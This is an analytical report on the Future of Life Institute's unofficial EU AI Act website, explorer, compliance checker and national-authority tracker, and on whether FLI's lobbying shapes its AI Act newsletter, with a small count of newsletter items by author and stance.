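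The older Explorer, which was still online next to the beta in late August, had the text of June 2024. FLI named the version but didn't warn readers that the Omnibus had changed it, so someone who read the law only on those pages could unknowingly be using superseded text. According to Holistic AI, which runs a rival unofficial site, the Omnibus changed 36 articles and inserted six new ones. The law firm Osborne Clarke already had a marked-up version of the whole Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by 30 July, three days after the changes took effect.

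### Tracking 27 governments

The country tracker is much more up to date. FLI first published it in November 2024. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025), a study of the national authorities, cites a version from May 2025. FLI updated the tracker again on 17 June 2026, and that update includes a vote in the Polish parliament from six days earlier.

For each country, FLI records which bodies will supervise AI systems on the market and which will oversee the organisations that test and certify them. It also lists the law or draft behind each choice, the number of bodies that protect fundamental rights, and notes. By FLI's count, nine member states had named both kinds of supervisor by June 2026, ten months after the deadline. Twelve had done so partly or had a proposal, and six had named neither. For four of those six (Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece), FLI's main clue is which ministry or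 office attended an AI Board meeting in September 2024.

In April 2026 the European Commission's official list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, named contact points for only eight countries, and three of those contact points were provisional. It listed none for Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, all of which FLI counts as finished. Denmark's law had been in force since August 2025 and Finland's since January 2026, so FLI was more up to date on at least those two. FLI may have been behind on Latvia. The Commission listed the country's consumer protection centre without marking the choice as provisional, while FLI had only a report recommending it.

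The figures for fundamental rights bodies need more care. These bodies can demand the documentation of high-risk systems, and each government decides which bodies to list. FLI reports nine for Ireland, 14 for Portugal and two for Slovakia. The Irish figure matches the government's announcement, *Minister Calleary announces key milestone in the implementation of the EU regulation* (Ireland's Department of Enterprise). The Portuguese and Slovak figures match the Commission data reported in *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act* (Kroet, 2025, Euronews).

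Sources give four different totals for Spain's fundamental rights authorities. Spain's first list, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Authorities protecting fundamental rights*, had 12 bodies in October 2024. Kroet reported 22 in May 2025. By October 2025 the list had grown to 36 in *Authorities protecting fundamental rights* by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. FLI gave 20 in June 2026, citing the Commission's consolidated list. A Spanish reader disputed the 22 in issue #77, but that figure came from the Commission and may have been its correct count at the time.

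Kroet explains that the totals depend on national law and the mandates it gives to watchdogs. Spain's 36 include many regional ombudsmen and five departments of the region of Murcia. The totals don't measure how well a country protects people's rights.

### The Commission's own tools

Article 62 requires the AI Office to run an information platform on the Act, as the law firm Reed Smith points out in *Get your AI Act together*. The Commission launched it on 8 October 2025, with a help desk that answers questions from the public (European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025)). The platform also has an "AI Act Explorer" and a "Compliance Checker", names FLI had been using since at least early 2024. FLI told its subscribers about the official tools twelve days after the launch, in Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #88*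 (2025).

*The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025) describes a test of the official tools by lawyers at ZwillGen. They liked that the checker gives a clear result with links to the relevant articles. But users have to know their role and whether they have a GPAI model or a GPAI system, which in ZwillGen's experience is what clients need help with. The checker also splits the definition of an AI system into five boxes. When the tester ticked only three, the result was that the Act didn't apply. FLI's checker leaves the same judgements to the user, though it shows the definition of each role beside the question.

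ZwillGen found the official Explorer very useful, but noted that some unofficial ones had better search results and more links within the text. The official text was no more current than FLI's. In September 2026 the European Commission's *Article 77* still had the wording from before the Omnibus, but unlike FLI, the Commission had put a notice at the top of the page to say so. For the CV company, the official timeline is the safer source of dates, and FLI can't match the official help desk.

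FLI states on the checker's page that it is "in no way affiliated with the European Union", and the Explorer's page has a similar line. Both are far down the page, and some people evidently miss them. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* gives the publisher of FLI's country tracker as "EU AI Act", which is the name of the law. RegImpact, a site that tracks regulation for businesses, presents two FLI resources as rules. Its *Overview of all AI Act National Implementation Plans* (2024) describes the tracker as already "effective", under the heading "What this rule actually says", and its *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* (2026) does the same with FLI's guide for recruitment firms.

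## Does FLI's lobbying shape what the newsletter reports?

FLI's lobbying probably has some influence on which topics the newsletter covers, but there is little sign that Uuk misrepresents FLI's opponents. The question is still reasonable because FLI has wanted specific things from the AI Act since 2021, and Uuk has been one of the people asking for them.

### What FLI wanted from the law

*FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2021) was FLI's first response to the Commission's proposal. It came out on 4 August 2021, about three weeks before the website. The reading note *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct* lists its main requests. FLI wanted developers to assess the risks of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuse, people affected by AI to have a right to legal action, and whistleblowers to be protected. It also wanted the law to cover harm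 to society as a whole, such as the effect of micro-targeted political advertising on an election. More radically, it wanted the AI Board to be able to change the Act "on its own and without restrictions", which the note's author considered risky.

By March 2022, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had set out ten topics in its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), including manipulation, conflicts of interest and regulatory sandboxes. General-purpose AI came first on the list and soon became the main subject of FLI's lobbying.

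FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) argues that if the Act left out general-purpose systems, the companies that built products on them would have to make those products comply. Many of these would be small European firms that couldn't fully understand the risks of a system they hadn't built. It adds that a single flaw in the underlying system could affect hundreds of products. FLI therefore drafted articles that put duties on the original developers, "almost exclusively" large American or Chinese companies. These developers would have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems in an EU database and pass an outside assessment before release.

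Ten civil society organisations, including Access Now and the digital rights network EDRi, also asked for duties on these developers in a letter that FLI published in October 2022 (Open Future, *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, 2022).

For the trilogue, Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, kept the outside assessment and added "know-your-customer" checks, which would require developers to monitor how other companies used their systems. They also wanted to close a loophole in the proposed rules that would have let a developer avoid its duties by declaring that nobody should use its system for high-risk purposes. They asked for a new EU agency, an AI Office, that would consult civil society.

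FLI got part of what it asked for. The Act sets binding duties for general-purpose models and creates an AI Office, though inside the Commission rather than as a separate agency. The Act doesn't require customer checks or a third-party conformity assessment for these models. It is hard to tell how much of this was FLI's doing, since Axel Voss and others in Parliament were pushing in the same direction.

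FLI is registered as number 787064543128-10 in the EU transparency register, where lobbyists declare their staff and spending. It had a three-person team in Brussels in late 2022. The German parliament also keeps a lobby register. FLI's June 2024 entry there, the Bundestag's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), gives its aim for the AI Act as the regulation of general-purpose AI models. Its current entry, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists artificialintelligenceact.eu among FLI's websites. FLI declared about €38.5 million in donations for 2025, nearly all from the Lightcone Foundation, and no spending on lobbying in Germany.

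### Uuk's own advocacy

Uuk was the contact person for the May 2022 paper. A month later, he and Kris Shrishak, who worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, complained in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022) that the first compromise text didn't address the harms of general-purpose systems.

Uuk's research was on the same subject. In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), two of whom worked at FLI, looked for a way to tell general-purpose systems from the rest. They thought the Council's definition was so broad that it might cover linear regression, a basic statistical method, and cited a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups believed their systems were general-purpose and 13% weren't sure.

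Uuk and colleagues suggested looking at "distinct tasks" and compared four tests: how many such tasks a system can do, how well it does them, how easily it adapts to new ones, and whether it develops unplanned abilities as it grows. They offered all four as a starting point, but each has problems. For example, developers could game a fixed number of tasks, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will emerge. In July, FLI's position paper also defined general-purpose systems by their "distinct" tasks, so the research and the lobbying were closely connected.

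Uuk's two roles were most visible in July 2025. In issue #81, published on the 8th, he summarised the companies' request for a delay and the Commission's refusal. Two days later, in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025), he and Laura Caroli urged the Commission to "resist these delay tactics" and wrote that some of the messaging about the Code of Practice had entered "the realm of propaganda". Caroli had spent ten years advising Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who worked on the Act.

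They argued that companies didn't need the Code to know what the law required, because the duties were in the Act itself, and that companies had known the start date for a year. Only a few companies faced the strictest rules, and many already had similar safety policies. They also thought the drafters had already weakened the Code substantially to accommodate industry. Caroli and Uuk disclosed that FLI had taken part in the drafting.

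Uuk was more restrained in his October 2026 interview with Jahangir. He mostly recounted what others said and did, much as he does in the newsletter, and mentioned several MEPs who see gaps in the law on liability. He said that neither the public nor European businesses are "totally protected" when AI companies run risky experiments, but it isn't clear whether this was his own view or the MEPs'.

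His latest submission is more technical. In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (19 November 2026), Uuk and Eliška Andrš broadly supported the planned rules on access to case files and limitation periods. They asked for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment on time limits.

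Uuk also has a management role. FLI's advert for a Brussels lobbyist, *EU Policy Advocate/Lead*, says the person hired will report to the Head of EU Policy and Research, which was Uuk's title in 2025.

### Why readers might suspect a slant

An editor can favour one side without writing anything false, by choosing what to include. The only official news in issue #77 was the AI Office's tender for outside help with the risks of advanced models. The tender was important, but it was also about FLI's central concern.

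The same issue has the most suspicious wording in the sample. Uuk began his summary of the investigation into Big Tech's influence on the Code with "according to" but soon dropped the attribution, so FLI told readers in its own voice that Big Tech "has successfully weaponised the US government" against EU rules. Two months later Uuk argued in his own name that the Code had become weaker and that civil society had had less access than the companies. He evidently agreed with the campaigners, and FLI was one of the groups taking part in the drafting, but he mentioned neither in #77.

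FLI treats the newsletter and its lobbying as parts of one project. It promotes the site and the newsletter next to its position papers on its page *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, and it hosts the May 2022 lobbying paper on the AI Act site. The site's *About us* page gives FLI's register number and mentions "policy engagement", as does the description of Uuk's audio edition. The newsletter's welcome line names FLI as the publisher but doesn't mention its lobbying on the law.

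Issue #115 is an example of why this matters. It came out five days after Uuk and Andrš submitted their feedback, and it included the three non-profits' open letter on full enforcement. Uuk didn't mention that FLI had just lobbied on enforcement procedure, but he also didn't use the issue to promote FLI's submission to his subscribers.

### Why the slant may be small

Uuk names and links his sources, so readers can compare his summaries with the originals. He also reports arguments against stricter rules. In #84, he described OpenAI's warning that about 1,000 US state bills could slow innovation without improving safety, and included its proposed alternative without adding a rebuttal.

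His loose attribution doesn't always favour FLI's side. In #19, FLI described the Center for Data Innovation's analysis as "showing" that the draft would wrongly classify many common products as high-risk. The word implies that the claim is true, though it came from a think tank that wanted a narrower law. The lapse in #77 may therefore have been careless condensing rather than advocacy.

FLI also has a selfish reason to be fair. Officials and compliance staff would have little use for a digest that left out half the debate, and FLI would lose a large audience.

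### A count of 24 items

Five issues of the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter* (#19, #77, #84, #93 and #103), spread over three and a half years, allow a rough test. Together they have 24 items under "Analyses".

"Stricter" here covers items that call for new rules or defend existing ones against weakening. Think tanks count as civil society and law firms as industry. An item with authors of different kinds takes the category of its first author.

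| Author | Stricter rules | Lighter rules | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Civil society | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Academia | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Press | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Public body | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FLI | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **7** | **2** | **15** | **24** |

Most items are news reports, legal explainers and practical guides that take no side. Of the nine that take a side, seven are for stricter rules. The seven include Access Now's call in #19 for bans on some uses of AI against migrants, and an op-ed in #84 by the law professor Anu Bradford, who wants Europe to withstand pressure to abandon regulation. The two on the other side are the Center for Data Innovation's complaint and OpenAI's letter.

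The seven-to-two split is weak evidence. If each of the nine had been equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. Some of the labels are also debatable. Bradford mainly defends the existing law, and so do Lisa Soder and Ema Prović, who wrote about the Code in #84. Without these two items, the split is five to two. The European Digital SME Alliance, which wanted a well-funded AI Office, counts as "neither" but could count as "stricter".

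Uuk could choose which side to lead with in only two of the five issues, #19 and #84, which is too few to tell whether he orders items to favour stricter rules. The first analysis does favour stricter rules in four of the five, which would have happened only once in 125 times if he had shuffled the items in each issue at random. But #77 and #93 each had just one item that took a side, so he could have got the same result by leading with a strong opinion, whichever side it was on.

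Six of the 24 items are mainly about general-purpose models or the companies that develop them, and none is mainly about extreme risk. The others cover subjects such as migration, fines, car makers and deepfake labels. An editor pushing FLI's agenda at every opportunity would have chosen different topics.

The count covers only what Uuk included, which is a bigger weakness than its small size. Seven to two would be a strong tilt if industry groups published twice as many papers as campaigners in those weeks, but it might be a fair reflection of the debate if campaigners published far more. To find out, someone would have to collect everything published on the Act over several fortnights and compare it with what Uuk chose. The five issues are also less than 5% of the total and aren't a random sample. They do show that the newsletter isn't just a channel for FLI's own views.

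### FLI's own work

Both FLI items explain the law, and Uuk discloses the connection each time. In #84 he introduces Santeri Koivula, co-author of a guide for whistleblowers, as an EU Fellow at FLI. In #103 the Future of Life Institute identifies a guide to the Act's transparency duties as its own.

The disclosure is incomplete, though, because Uuk doesn't say in either item that FLI runs the site hosting the guides. He writes that the first guide is on "the AI Act website" and the second on "the EU AI Act website", and a newcomer could easily take the site for an official one. He knows the site is prominent, since his Tech Policy Press biography describes it as one of the top hits in searches for the AI Act.

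The sample also includes FLI's allies. Access Now signed FLI's open letter in October 2022, and less than two months later Uuk put Access Now's statement on migration first among the analyses in #19. The item didn't mention the letter, but this is a minor omission because the statement was about a different topic. Mozilla's item, also in #19, was closer to FLI's lobbying. It reported the argument that duties should fall on the companies "best able to comply", which was also FLI's argument for regulating the developers of general-purpose AI.

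### Criticism of FLI in Brussels

The most direct criticism dates from late 2022, when POLITICO profiled FLI shortly after Elon Musk, its best-known donor, bought Twitter. According to NEWS.am's summary, POLITICO described FLI as a Musk-backed lobby group with ties to effective altruism and reported that some people worried it would distract from more pressing issues by focusing on unlikely threats. Kai Zenner, who advised Voss, considered FLI "sometimes a bit too worried about technology" but also pragmatic and competent.

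Brakel replied by pointing to harms that had already occurred, such as plane crashes in which nobody could overrule the autopilot. Uuk had made a related point on the EA Forum earlier that year. He thought people who worry about bias and discrimination had good reason to care about general-purpose systems too, because these systems could make such problems worse.

AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, makes the distraction argument more sharply in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. It points to the open letter FLI published in March 2023, which called for a moratorium on new language models. Politicians were then discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and AlgorithmWatch suspects that talk of future risks served to distract them, to the benefit of AI companies. AlgorithmWatch's milder *Position Paper* takes long-term risks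 seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives.

FLI's record on this law doesn't fit the idea that talk of extreme risk protects AI companies. It spent 2022 and 2023 asking for binding duties on those companies, and according to NEWS.am, Google and Microsoft were on the losing side of its arguments. The worry that such talk draws attention away from other problems is harder to dismiss, because lawmakers have limited time. In the five issues, though, Uuk gave plenty of space to the problems AlgorithmWatch wants politicians to address, including predictive policing, surveillance of migrants and deepfakes.

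Searches turn up no published criticism that the newsletter or the site is biased. That is only weak evidence that they are unbiased, since few people review a free newsletter or a legal reference site.
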